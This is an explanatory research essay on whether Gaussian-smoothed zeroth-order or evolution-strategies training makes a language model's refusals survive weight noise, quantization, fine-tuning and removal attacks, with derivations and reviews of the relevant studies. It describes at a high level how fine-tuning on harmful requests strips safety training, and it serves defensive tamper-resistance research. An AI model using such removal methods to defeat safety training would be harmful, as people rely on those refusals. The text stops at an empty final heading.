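# Does Gaussian-smoothed zeroth-order optimisation make a language model's safety behaviour survive changes to its weights?

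## The question, and what a zeroth-order update optimises

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before release, developers usually put the model through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. Some developers then publish the weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware alter them. The altered model may no longer refuse these requests.

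Zeroth-order (ZO) optimisation is a training method that might help a language model's safety behaviour survive changes to its weights. It uses only values of the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its training examples, taken at randomly perturbed weights. Ordinary training is first-order (FO). It uses backpropagation, a backward pass through the network, to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. An optimiser such as SGD or Adam then uses the gradient to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. Because a ZO method measures the loss around the current weights, it lowers, on average, the loss over a whole neighbourhood of them. If a model refuses harmful requests everywhere in that neighbourhood, it should still refuse after someone changes its weights slightly. How much protection this gives depends on who changes the weights.

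### Who changes the weights, and how

A language model can lose its safety training without anyone intending it. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the known causes, which range from hardware faults to sabotage. A fault can corrupt stored weights at random. Researchers imitate this damage by adding an independent draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution to every weight. This can bring out unsafe answers even though nobody chooses the direction in which the weights move.

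People quantize a model to make it cheaper to run. They store its weights, and sometimes its activations (the intermediate values that the network computes), in fewer bits. W4A16, for example, means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby value that the smaller format can hold. The weights and the rounding rule completely determine the resulting error, so it is the same every time for a given model and rule, even though it looks like noise.

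Customers who adapt a model to their own task fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own data. They usually don't intend to weaken its refusals, but Liu, Wu and colleagues cite evidence that even benign fine-tuning can do so. In a removal attack, someone deliberately changes the weights to strip out the safety behaviour, typically by fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safety behaviour survives such attacks. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model answers instead of refusing, so a lower figure is safer.

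A related problem arises in unlearning, where developers train a model to lose chosen knowledge, such as facts useful for building weapons. Someone may later fine-tune the model to bring that knowledge back, which is called relearning. Relearning and removal attacks both move the weights in a direction that serves a goal. Noise and rounding do not, and this difference distinguishes them from the other two more clearly than the size of the change does.

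### The two-point update

Write x for the list of all d weights and f(x) for the loss. The method has one special setting, the smoothing scale σ, which is the standard deviation, per weight, of the Gaussian noise used in training. (Papers also write it as λ, β, μ or ε.) One training run looks like this:

```
repeat:
    pick a batch of training examples
    draw u, a list of d independent numbers from N(0, 1)
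    a = loss on the batch at weights x + σu
    b = loss on the batch at weights x − σu
    g = (a − b) · u / (2σ)
    x = x − η · g
```

Here η is the learning rate, or step size, and the two-point estimator g replaces the gradient. The method shifts all the weights at once from their current values, first in a random direction u and then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two losses. The update moves the weights away from u if the loss was higher on the u side, and towards u if it was lower. A bigger difference gives a longer step. Each step needs two forward passes, the same computation that the model performs when it answers a question, and no backward pass.

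A single g is a poor guess at the gradient of f. Its average over all possible draws of u is exactly the gradient of something else, the smoothed loss

F(x) = E[f(x + σu)],

where E denotes the average over u. The proof below follows Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*. Start by writing the average as an integral, with φ for the density of the standard Gaussian, which is proportional to exp(−‖u‖²/2):

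F(x) = ∫ f(x + σu) φ(u) du.

Now change the variable to y = x + σu:

F(x) = σ⁻ᵈ ∫ f(y) φ((y − x)/σ) dy.

This moves x out of the loss and into the Gaussian, whose derivative is easy. The gradient of φ((y − x)/σ) with respect to x is φ((y − x)/σ) · (y − x)/σ². Put that under the integral and change the variable back, so that y − x becomes σu again:

∇F(x) = E[f(x + σu) u] / σ.

One more step brings in the second measurement. The Gaussian is symmetric, so −u is exactly as likely as u, and replacing one by the other leaves the average unchanged: ∇F(x) = −E[f(x − σu) u] / σ. Taking half of each expression gives

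∇F(x) = E[(f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)) u] / (2σ) = E[g].

The argument does not require f to be differentiable, so the loss may have jumps and corners, provided it does not grow so fast that the averages do not exist. ZO methods can therefore train directly on quantities like accuracy, which backpropagation cannot handle.

### What smoothing adds to the loss

To see how F differs from f, expand f around x for small σ:

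f(x + σu) = f(x) + σ u·∇f(x) + (σ²/2) uᵀHu + smaller terms.

H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss, which records how the slope changes as the weights move. Averaging over u removes the middle term, because each component of u has mean zero. In the last term, products of two different components also average to zero while each squared component averages to one, so only the diagonal of H remains. Its sum is the trace of the Hessian, Tr H, which equals the sum of the loss's curvatures over all weight directions. Hence

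F(x) ≈ f(x) + (σ²/2) Tr H(x).

The formula is exact when f is quadratic. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Optimization Finds Flat Minima*, interpret the second term as a hidden penalty on sharpness, since a ZO step on average descends the loss plus σ²/2 times the trace.

As an example, a loss over a single weight has two valleys, both reaching zero at the bottom. Near the bottom, the loss is 50 times the squared distance in the steep valley (curvature 100) and half the squared distance in the gentle one (curvature 1). An FO optimiser at either bottom stays there because the gradient is zero. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 adds σ²/2 = 0.005 times the curvature, so the smoothed losses at the two bottoms are 0.5 and 0.005, provided both valleys are much wider than 0.1. The smoothed loss is therefore 100 times lower at the bottom of the gentle valley, although the original loss is the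 same at both.

The smoothed loss can rank one valley above another without moving the optimiser between them. Inside a perfectly quadratic valley the curvature is the same everywhere, so smoothing only adds a constant to the loss, and the average ZO step equals the gradient step. The penalty changes the average step only where the curvature varies. For example, a long valley in two weights might have a level floor that is narrow at one end and wide at the other. The original loss is zero all along the floor, but the smoothed loss is higher at the narrow end, so a ZO optimiser drifts towards the wide end. Large networks, which have many more weights than their fine-tuning data can determine, probably have floors like this.

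A flat minimum is a low-loss point around which the loss rises slowly, and the trace measures this on average over directions. A minimum with a low trace can still be steep in one direction. Suppose a model has a million weights. At one minimum, a single direction has curvature 100 and the others have none, so the trace is 100. At another, every direction has curvature 0.001, so the trace is 1,000. The first minimum is ten times flatter by the trace, but its steepest direction has 100,000 times the curvature of any direction at the second. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an FO method that targets the worst direction. At each step, it searches for the nearby weights where the loss is highest and lowers the loss there.

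The effect of smoothing depends on the size of σ. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows et al., 2025) analyses what happens as models grow. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length close to σ√d, so the perturbed weights almost always lie in a thin shell at that distance from the original weights. If σ is well below 1/√d, the shell is so small that the average update approaches the ordinary gradient and smoothing has almost no effect. For eight billion weights, that threshold is about 0.00001. This figure is a rough guide at best, because the result describes a limit and assumes that the norm of the weight vector does not grow with d. If σ is far too large, the smoothed loss can have its minimum where the unperturbed model performs badly.

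### The price of doing without gradients

The average of g may be exact, but individual draws scatter widely around it. As σ shrinks, g approaches (u·∇f)u, the slope along u multiplied by u. To find its mean squared length, turn the coordinate axes so that the gradient lies along the first one. The quantity to average is then ‖∇f‖² · u₁²(u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d²). For a standard Gaussian u₁⁴ averages 3, and each of the other d − 1 products averages 1. The total is

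(d + 2) ‖∇f‖².

Of that, only 3‖∇f‖² lies along the gradient. The remaining (d − 1)‖∇f‖² is perpendicular to it. Choosing the random directions differently hardly helps. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) gives a total of d‖∇f‖² for directions drawn from a sphere. Averaging n draws per step divides the variance by n but takes 2n forward passes, so matching backpropagation this way would take a number of passes comparable to the number of weights. In Nesterov's bounds for convex problems, zeroth-order optimisation likewise takes up to about d times as many steps as gradient descent.

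One remedy is to perturb fewer directions. *Towards Fast LLM Fine-tuning through Zeroth-Order Optimization with Projected Gradient-Aligned Perturbations* (Mi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) confines the noise to a small subspace estimated from earlier steps, and reports up to 81% fewer training iterations. Perturbing q directions instead of d changes the factor d + 2 to q + 2. The drawback for robustness is that the smoothing then covers only those q directions, so the penalty no longer includes curvature in the others.

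The scatter also limits how sharply curved a minimum ZO training can settle in, an effect that is easy to mistake for smoothing. *Zeroth-Order Optimization at the Edge of Stability* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies when ZO training stays near a minimum and when its own noise drives it away. Plain gradient descent on a quadratic stays near the minimum if the step size η is below 2/λ, where λ is the largest curvature. The ZO limit depends on all the curvatures and lies between 2/(Tr H + 2λ) and 2/Tr H, where the trace Tr H is their sum. A ZO run therefore cannot settle where the trace exceeds 2/η, which is 20,000 for η = 0.0001. In the paper's test on a small image classifier, trained on its full dataset at every step, the trace rose to just under 2/η and levelled off.

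The smoothing scale σ does not affect this limit, because on a quadratic the two-point difference gives the exact slope along u for any σ. A large step size can therefore keep the trace low even when σ is too small for the smoothing to matter. If a ZO-trained model turns out flatter than an FO-trained one, the smoothed loss and the noisy steps are both possible reasons.

### From traffic lights to language models

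*Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) introduced an engineering method that perturbs all parameters at once, for problems where only noisy measurements of a function are available. The older method changed one parameter at a time, so each added parameter required more measurements. Spall's method needs two measurements per step regardless of the number of parameters. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) describes uses such as timing traffic signals and locating buried objects from electrical measurements. In the buried-object case, a search took about 4 minutes instead of 6 to 7 hours. Spall's formula divides by each component of the perturbation, whereas the modern one multiplies by it. The two agree when every component is +1 or −1, but Gaussian components can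 be arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by such values would give enormous steps.

Nesterov's 2011 paper, later published with Vladimir Spokoiny as *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (2017), supplied the Gaussian version and its theory. It also explains why interest in gradient-free methods had declined. In the early 1980s, researchers established that a computer can obtain the whole gradient of a function with at most about four times the computation needed for the function itself, which seemed to leave little reason to work without gradients. But the technique for doing this has to store all the intermediate results, and Nesterov listed lack of memory among the reasons for renewed interest in gradient-free methods.

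Researchers adopted the method for large language models because it saves memory. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presented MeZO, a version of the two-point update that needs no more memory than running the model. Instead of storing u, MeZO keeps the seed of the random number generator and regenerates u each time it perturbs or updates the weights. On one 80-gigabyte graphics processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion weights, while backpropagation with Adam could train one with 2.7 billion. On 7 of 11 tasks with OPT-13B, an openly available 13-billion-weight model, MeZO beat ordinary fine-tuning or came within one percentage point of it.

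It took 20,000 steps to do so, against 625 for Adam. That is 32 times as many, far below the factor of billions that d would suggest. Malladi and colleagues explain the gap by the shape of the loss after pretraining, where most of the curvature is in relatively few directions, and by prompts that make the new task resemble the text prediction the model already does. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) are more guarded about this success in *Position*, although the essay defends ZO methods as underexplored. In their tests on Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, most ZO methods lost a good deal of accuracy without the helpful prompts. The success was therefore partly due to easy tasks. The results with prompts on sentiment classification are little evidence of whether safety training is easy in the same sense.

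According to Liu, Lang and colleagues, before 2023 people mostly used ZO methods to attack or prompt models whose internals they could not see. The main use now is fine-tuning with little memory. *TerMeZO* (2026) applies it to models that run on small devices and have weights limited to three values, and *ZorBA* (2026) applies it to federated training, in which many machines improve a shared model without pooling their data. Sarkar and colleagues work with evolution strategies, a close relative that tries many random perturbations per step (over a million in their largest runs). They have trained a language model from scratch entirely in integer arithmetic. Nearly all of this work aims to save memory, increase speed or do without gradients. Robustness came up as a possible by-product when Malladi and colleagues remarked in passing that a non-zero σ may improve generalisation by favouring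 less sharp solutions.

### Smoothing without giving up backpropagation

That by-product does not depend on avoiding gradients. If f is differentiable, one can differentiate the smoothed loss inside the average:

∇F(x) = E[∇f(x + σu)].

The right-hand side describes an update that adds Gaussian noise to the weights, computes the gradient there by backpropagation, removes the noise, and applies the gradient to the original weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues point out that this update minimises, on average, the same smoothed loss as the two-point method. Randomised smoothing (RS) generally means replacing a function with its average under Gaussian noise, and as a training method it means this update.

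RS steps also vary far less than those of the two-point estimator. On a quadratic, the gradient at the noisy weights differs from the true gradient by σHu, whose mean squared length is σ² times the sum of the squared curvatures. This goes to zero as σ does, while the variance of the two-point estimator stays at roughly d times the squared gradient norm. However, RS lacks the two-point estimator's memory savings.

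Training can avoid backpropagation without smoothing the loss. Forward-mode differentiation computes the exact slope along u during a forward pass, which amounts to setting σ to zero, so the penalty on the trace vanishes. The two-point estimator both smooths the loss and avoids backpropagation, so an experiment that compares ZO training only with ordinary FO training cannot show which of these made the difference, or whether the ZO run merely moved the weights less far. A comparison with RS at the same σ would partly separate these explanations.

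### What the hopeful argument needs

Zeroth-order training can protect a published model against people who want to remove its refusals only if three things are true. It must reach a flatter point than first-order training would. That flatness must protect the refusals against random changes to the weights. The protection must also extend to deliberate changes.

The smoothed loss is a reason to expect ZO training to reach a flatter point, and Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that it does for convex losses. But a language model's loss is not convex, and safety training runs for a limited number of very noisy steps, at whatever σ the developer picked. FO training also tends towards flatter points. We therefore need measurements to tell whether the ZO model ends up flatter in practice.

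Protection against random weight changes nearly follows from the definitions. Liu, Wu and colleagues measure fragility by the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise, E[f(x + ρu)] − f(x), where ρ is the scale of the noise in the test. By the expansion above, this is about (ρ²/2) Tr H, so a smaller trace means a smaller rise, as long as ρ is small enough for the expansion to hold. But users and attackers care whether the model refuses, and a modest rise in average loss could leave every refusal in place or remove many of them. The argument fits quantization less neatly, because the trace should predict the damage fairly well if rounding errors fall without regard to the steep directions, but not if they line up with them.

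Extending the claim to chosen weight changes is the hardest step to defend, because of how random noise behaves in high dimensions. With eight billion weights and σ = 0.001, a typical noise vector has length σ√d, about 89, but it moves the weights by only about 0.001 along any one direction fixed in advance, because its length is spread over eight billion directions. A shift of 1 in a single well-chosen direction is only about a ninetieth as long as the noise vector, but it is a thousand standard deviations out along that direction, where training almost never sampled. Smoothing does guarantee robustness to chosen changes, but only to short ones, and the experiments on Qwen2.5-7B use that guarantee. An attacker who fine-tunes the model needs no clever search to find a damaging direction, because the gradient of their own loss supplies one at every step. Fine-tuning on a customer's harmless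 data also moves the weights in particular directions, and whether these overlap with the directions that refusals depend on varies with the data.

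## Simulated walkers: evolution strategies and noise-tolerant weights

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran an early direct test of whether smoothing produces weights that tolerate noise. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, they trained small networks to make a simulated humanoid robot walk, then added random noise to the weights and measured how much reward the networks kept.

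The training method was evolution strategies (ES). The name covers a large family of methods, and Lehman and colleagues use it for one that keeps σ fixed. Training tries to raise a reward R, where the methods described so far lower a loss. At each step, ES draws N random directions u₁ to u_N, measures the reward at each set of perturbed weights, and moves the weights x along

g = (1/(Nσ)) Σ R(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ.

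Directions that earned more reward contribute more to the update. On average, g is the gradient of the smoothed reward E[R(x + σu)], for the same reason that the two-point estimator follows the smoothed loss. Because σ is fixed, the noise cannot shrink to fit a narrow region of good weights, so ES should favour regions where most perturbed networks do well.

### Narrow peaks in two dimensions

Lehman and colleagues first compared ES with finite differences on invented landscapes with two parameters. Their finite-difference method estimates the slope by changing each parameter by a tiny amount, so it climbs the original reward with almost no smoothing.

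In one landscape, a path rises to the right but gets narrower. Finite differences follows it to the end, while ES with σ = 0.12 stops partway because it climbs the reward averaged over noise of scale σ. If the reward across the path is a bell curve of height h and width w, averaging reduces the height at the centre to h · w/√(w² + σ²). With σ = 0.12, a stretch of width 0.12 keeps 71% of its height and a stretch of width 0.03 keeps 24%. The narrower stretch would have to be almost three times as high to match the wider one after averaging.

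Smoothing can also help the search. In a landscape with a row of small peaks leading up to a large one, finite differences and ES with σ = 0.002 both get stuck on the first small peak. With σ = 0.048, ES moves from one peak to the next and gets stuck on the last. With σ = 0.16, it passes over all of them and reaches the highest region.

A third landscape has a ring of high reward around a small hole where the reward is zero. ES with σ = 0.16 settles in the middle of the hole, where the average reward is high because most of its perturbed samples land on the ring. But the unperturbed point itself has zero reward, which matters because people normally use the unperturbed network after training.

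### The walking test

In the walking task, a network controls a simulated humanoid and earns reward for walking fast while using little energy. The network has two hidden layers of 256 units and about 167,000 weights. Lehman and colleagues compared three training methods, training ten networks independently with each.

ES used σ = 0.02 and 10,000 trial walks per step. The second method, a genetic algorithm, makes each generation of networks by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of the best 5% of the previous one. ES adds the same kind of noise, but the genetic algorithm selects each network for its own reward and ignores how well its neighbours do. It needed a much smaller σ of 0.00224, because larger mutations ruined the walkers too often for the population to improve. The third method, TRPO, is an FO reinforcement learning method. The network learns from rewards for its own actions, with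 no noise added to its weights.

To match the walkers for performance, Lehman and colleagues took each one from the point in training where its method reached a reward of about 6,000, a common threshold for a competent gait. ES reached it at step 100, the genetic algorithm at generation 1,000 and TRPO at step 350. They measured each walker's reward over 1,000 trials, then made 1,000 noisy copies of it and ran each copy 100 times. The robustness score is the median reward of the noisy copies divided by the reward of the original.

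Under noise of scale 0.02, the ES walkers kept a significantly larger share of their reward than the others (p < 0.01). They also did better than the genetic algorithm's walkers did under noise of only 0.00224, about a ninth as large. Lehman and colleagues show the size of these gaps only in a plot.

The genetic algorithm's poor result suggests that adding noise during training is not enough to make weights tolerant. TRPO, a first-order method, came second without perturbing the weights, ahead of the genetic algorithm at either noise level. A first-order method can therefore also produce some tolerance.

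The test also favoured ES, because the noise had the same scale as in ES training. It measured almost exactly what ES had optimised, and provides little evidence about larger or deliberately chosen weight changes. The noise had the same absolute size for all three methods, so if ES produced larger weights, the noise would have been smaller relative to those weights.

ES with a tiny σ would have been the best control, since it would differ from the original only in the amount of smoothing. It would have been hard to run because random variation in reward between walks would mask the effect of such a small perturbation. Lehman and colleagues say this is why the task all but requires a large σ.

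### Does the difference vanish in high dimensions?

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, argue that ES and finite differences become equivalent as the number of weights grows. Their version of finite differences takes the same random steps σuᵢ as ES. It divides each change in reward by the length of the step to get a slope, multiplies the slope by the direction of the step, and averages:

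(1/N) Σ [(R(x + σuᵢ) − R(x)) / (σ‖uᵢ‖)] · uᵢ/‖uᵢ‖.

The two lengths in the denominators multiply to ‖uᵢ‖², which is close to d for almost every draw when d is large. The term containing R(x) averages to zero because the directions average to zero. This leaves g/d, the ES update with a smaller step size.

This requires the steps to have nearly equal lengths. Their relative spread is about 1/√(2d), or 0.17% for the walker and less than 0.001% for a model with seven billion weights, so both easily meet the condition. In two dimensions the spread is 52%, which Raisbeck and colleagues give as part of their explanation for the toy landscapes. The argument also needs enough samples for the R(x) term to average out. The walker used 10,000 per step. ES for language models typically uses about 30, but it first subtracts their mean reward, which removes most of that term.

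However, the finite differences in this proof use large steps, each of length σ√d, which is about 8 for the walker. The proof therefore shows that two methods with equally large steps agree, but not whether either follows the ordinary gradient. Raisbeck and colleagues accept that the methods follow it only if σ is small, though they doubt that ES would work at a larger σ.

The walking results suggest that σ = 0.02 was not small in this sense. If the reward changed linearly over a distance of 8, noise would help as often as it hurt, so the median noisy copy would match the original and all three methods would score 1. The scores differed significantly, so the reward around at least some of the walkers must curve a good deal within that distance.

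Smoothing changes the gradient only where the curvature varies. Sarkar and colleagues prove that for a cubic function, the gap between the smoothed and ordinary gradients can grow in proportion to σ²d. For the walker, σ²d is about 67, so the gap could be large but isn't necessarily.

### Evolution strategies on language models

For several years, researchers applied ES only to networks with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it to tune all the weights of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They set σ to 0.001 and used 30 perturbations per step, whereas earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. Their main task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. ES raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 31.2% to 66.8%, while PPO and GRPO, two common FO reinforcement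 learning methods, reached 55.1% and 54.2%. In a second experiment, they trained the model to give shorter answers, using σ values from 0.0005 to 0.0015.

Sarkar and colleagues made larger populations practical by building each perturbation from small matrices. They tuned RWKV-7 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion weights and generated 8,192 answers in parallel when training the 7-billion-weight model on school mathematics.

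Qiu and colleagues cite the walking experiment when they suggest that ES-tuned models should tolerate weight noise better. They also suggest that these models should resist adversarial attacks and be less likely to lose what they learned when they are fine-tuned again. This is a more general version of the hopeful argument about safety, but their experiments do not test it.

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues tested the part about noise a year later in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). They tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps, again with σ = 0.001 and 30 perturbations, and saved the model every 100 steps. They then made 300 noisy copies of the saved models at each of several noise scales from 0.0001 to 0.002 and measured the copies' reward on the training problems.

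Before tuning, noise hardly changed the average reward. After 100 steps it consistently lowered the reward, and after 500 steps it lowered it more. On Sudoku, typical copies at the training σ of 0.001 scored several standard deviations below the original. For much of the run, every perturbed copy did worse than the current model, yet the model kept improving, which is the paradox in the paper's title. The model could improve because some copies did less badly than others, and those differences indicated which directions were better.

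So the model's performance on these tasks became less tolerant of noise as ES improved it, even at the scale of noise used in training. Some of this is unsurprising, since a model that solves few puzzles has little performance to lose. Dailey and colleagues did not run the same test on a gradient-trained model, so ES may still produce more tolerance than GRPO would. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that ES at this σ moves a language model to weights where noise does little harm.

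It also bears on the argument about finite differences. With seven billion weights and σ = 0.001, each perturbation is about 84 long. If the reward were linear over that distance, about half of the copies would beat the original. A sizeable fraction did at the start of training, but almost none did later, so the linear approximation fails as the model improves. Even so, directions that did relatively well at a large σ tended to do relatively well at a small one. ES may therefore still be following something close to the ordinary gradient, with only a weak bias towards flatter regions.

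A developer cannot simply raise σ to strengthen that pull. In a model of the reward that Dailey and colleagues analyse, the σ that gives the fastest improvement satisfies

σ⁴ = 2s² / Tr(H²),

where H is the Hessian of the reward and s measures its jaggedness, meaning the erratic jumps in score that even very small weight changes cause. Below this σ, the jumps hide the slope. Above it, curvature does. In their Sudoku runs, σ = 0.0001 and 0.00025 gave much slower progress than 0.001, and values that were too large also hurt.

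### Drift and forgetting

ES moves a language model's weights much further than GRPO does, mostly in directions irrelevant to the task. Dailey and colleagues estimate that with N = 30 perturbations and d = 7 billion weights, each step moves the weights about 15,000 times as far perpendicular to the gradient as along it. These perpendicular movements add up like a random walk, so the total distance after T steps is about η√(Td/N), where η is the step size.

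*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested this formula on Qwen3-4B, with σ = 0.0015, η = 0.00075 and N = 30. The formula predicts a distance of 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400 steps spread over four tasks. The measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. GRPO moved the same model by 1.0 after the first task and 1.8 after the fourth.

This drift is weight noise for any behaviour that the reward leaves out. After 400 steps it comes to about 0.0027 per weight, nearly twice the σ used in training. If a developer used ES to teach a safety-trained model arithmetic, the drift would affect its refusals, but training would not select for refusals that survive it. None of these studies of ES-tuned language models measured refusals or any other safety behaviour, so the nearest evidence is about general abilities.

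That evidence is mixed. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown with ES and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. Countdown performance levelled off after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed stable. Hoy and colleagues found that ES lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks, while it ended at 78.3% with GRPO. But on a test of instruction-following, ES raised the score by 2.2 points and GRPO lowered it by 1.3.

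Ba, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, 2026) found little forgetting, although ES moved the models' weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO did. After they tuned Qwen2.5-7B on school mathematics, its single-answer accuracy on five other tests changed by about one percentage point at most. They think the losses Abdi and colleagues reported came from overfitting to only 200 training examples. They could also undo most of the weight changes, starting with the smallest, before accuracy on the trained task dropped noticeably.

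The distance a model's weights have moved is therefore a poor guide to what the model has lost. Hoy and colleagues also moved a tuned model's weights further in the directions ES and GRPO had taken them, and in random directions. Over the same distance, performance on the general tests fell at similar rates in the ES and random directions, but faster in the GRPO direction. GRPO had preserved general knowledge better only because it moved the weights so little.

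## A theorem on flat minima and its test on RoBERTa

The experiments with evolution strategies measured how much noise hurts a trained model, but they do not show whether smoothing leads to a flat minimum in principle. Zhang and colleagues proved that smoothing leads to one for a class of convex losses. But when they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, ordinary gradient descent reached a flatter solution than smoothing did in most cases.

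The paper defines a flat minimum as a point with the lowest possible loss and, among all points with that loss, the smallest Hessian trace. A minimum that is flatter than its neighbours does not qualify if a flatter one with the same loss exists anywhere else.

### A loss with many equally good minima

The paper's example is the loss (yᵀz − 1)²/2, where y and z are lists of n weights each and yᵀz is the sum of their products. It resembles the loss of a very small network with two layers, y and z, whose combined output should be 1. With n = 1, y = 1 and z = 1 give zero loss, and so do y = 10 and z = 0.1. The trace is ‖y‖² + ‖z‖², which is 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second. The flat minima are the balanced ones, where y = z and both have length 1.

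Gradient descent with small steps changes y at the rate −(yᵀz − 1)z and z at the rate −(yᵀz − 1)y. Define the imbalance as B = (‖y‖² − ‖z‖²)/2. Its rate of change is the dot product of y with y's rate of change, minus the same product for z. Both products equal −(yᵀz − 1)yᵀz, so B stays constant. Gradient descent therefore keeps its initial imbalance, even if that leads to a sharp minimum.

The smoothed loss adds σ²/2 times the trace, plus a constant. (For most losses this formula is only approximate, but here it is exact.) The average ZO update therefore has an extra −σ²y in the first layer and −σ²z in the second, which gives

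dB/dt = −σ²‖y‖² + σ²‖z‖² = −2σ²B,

where t is the number of steps times the step size. The average imbalance shrinks as e^(−2σ²t), and the effect vanishes as σ goes to zero.

Zhang and colleagues ran this example with n = 100 and σ = 0.1 for 100,000 steps of size 0.001. By the formula, that should reduce the average imbalance to 14% of its starting value. With σ = 0.001, a typical value for language models, the same run would reduce it by only 0.02%. In their tests, ZO training reduced the trace, while gradient descent and a version of ZO training with σ taken to zero left it almost unchanged. That version, a control the walking experiment lacked, avoids backpropagation but does not smooth, so the fall in the trace must come from smoothing. A larger σ reduced the trace more but left a larger error in the loss.

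The extra terms −σ²y and −σ²z are the same ones that weight decay adds, a common addition to first-order training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In this example, gradient descent with the right amount of weight decay would balance the two layers just as well.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers convex losses, which excludes the example above. It also needs three smoothness constants. L₁ limits how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, L₂ does the same for the second derivatives, and L₃ for the third. Given these, ZO training brings the expected trace to within ε of the flattest minimum's after a number of steps of order

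d⁴/ε², with σ of order ε^½/d^(3/2).

The expected loss is then within order ε/d² of the minimum. This bound applies to the weights at a randomly chosen step of the run, not the last one.

The proof tracks the squared distance between the current weights and the minimiser of the penalised loss P(x) = f(x) + (σ²/2) Tr H(x). Convexity ensures that the average update reduces this distance, while the scatter of the two-point estimator increases it. The smoothness constants limit the scatter and keep P close to the smoothed loss. Summing over all T steps shows that P exceeds its minimum by at most order d/T + σ⁴d³.

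The trace counts for only σ²/2 of its value in P, so an error in P can hide an error in the trace that is 2/σ² times as large. The excess trace is therefore at most of order

d/(σ²T) + σ²d³.

Keeping the second term below ε requires σ² to be of order ε/d³. The first term then requires T to be of order d/(σ²ε), which is d⁴/ε². In the standard analysis, bringing only the loss to within ε of its minimum takes on the order of d/ε steps.

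Zhang and colleagues can relax some of the smoothness conditions by allowing more steps, but every version of the theorem requires convexity. They also outline how the proof would extend to randomised smoothing (RS).

### Eight billion weights

With d = 8 billion, d⁴ is about 4 × 10³⁹ steps, against MeZO's 20,000. The proof also requires

σ² ≤ √2 · L₁/(d^(3/2) · L₃),

so if L₁ = L₃, σ can be at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸, compared with roughly 10⁻³ in practice. A value of 10⁻³ would satisfy this condition only if L₁ were about 500 million times L₃. And this is the mildest of the theorem's four conditions on σ. If all three constants and ε are 1, the strictest one gives about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is too small to change a typical weight stored as a 32-bit number.

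These are worst-case bounds, and real losses may be much easier to optimise. Malladi and colleagues replace d with the effective rank r, which is the trace divided by the largest curvature. If a few directions contain most of the curvature, r is far smaller than d, and they prove that ZO training is then slower than SGD by a factor that depends on r. This is still a common explanation for why ZO fine-tuning works on language models, and *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh, 2026) repeats it.

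The assumption is plausible. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) describes a persistent pattern in trained networks, in which most curvatures are near zero and a few isolated ones are large. Malladi and colleagues relied on similar earlier findings because measuring the effective rank of a large language model required too much computation. On RoBERTa, Zhang and colleagues estimated traces far below the number of weights, which is also consistent with the assumption.

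A low effective rank explains how ZO training can lower the loss in a reasonable time, which is all that the result of Malladi and colleagues covers. It does not explain how ZO training could reach the flattest minimum in a reasonable time. The factor d³ in the bound on the trace comes from summing third derivatives over all triples of weights, and a low-rank Hessian at one point does not limit those derivatives. A similar assumption about third derivatives might reduce the factor, but someone would have to prove that and check whether the assumption holds.

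### Losses that are not convex

A convex loss has no negative curvature anywhere. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimates the curvatures of an OpenAI model with 120 billion weights on a standard text dataset, and finds that some are very large and negative. The estimate is rough, but it is hard to reconcile with convexity. Negative curvature also makes the trace harder to interpret, because curvatures of +100 and −100 cancel even though neither direction is flat.

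Zhang and colleagues note that their analysis still works if training starts in a region where the loss is convex, and they leave the general case open. Bruno and Lim (2026), in *Zeroth-Order Langevin Dynamics for Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization*, prove a result for nonconvex losses, but for a different algorithm, which adds a second Gaussian noise term to every update so that training can escape a poor local minimum. They also assume that the loss curves upwards at large distances, which a neural network's loss generally does not do without weight decay. Their σ shrinks at least as fast as 1/d, so for eight billion weights it would be about 10⁻¹⁰ or less.

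### Tests on convex problems

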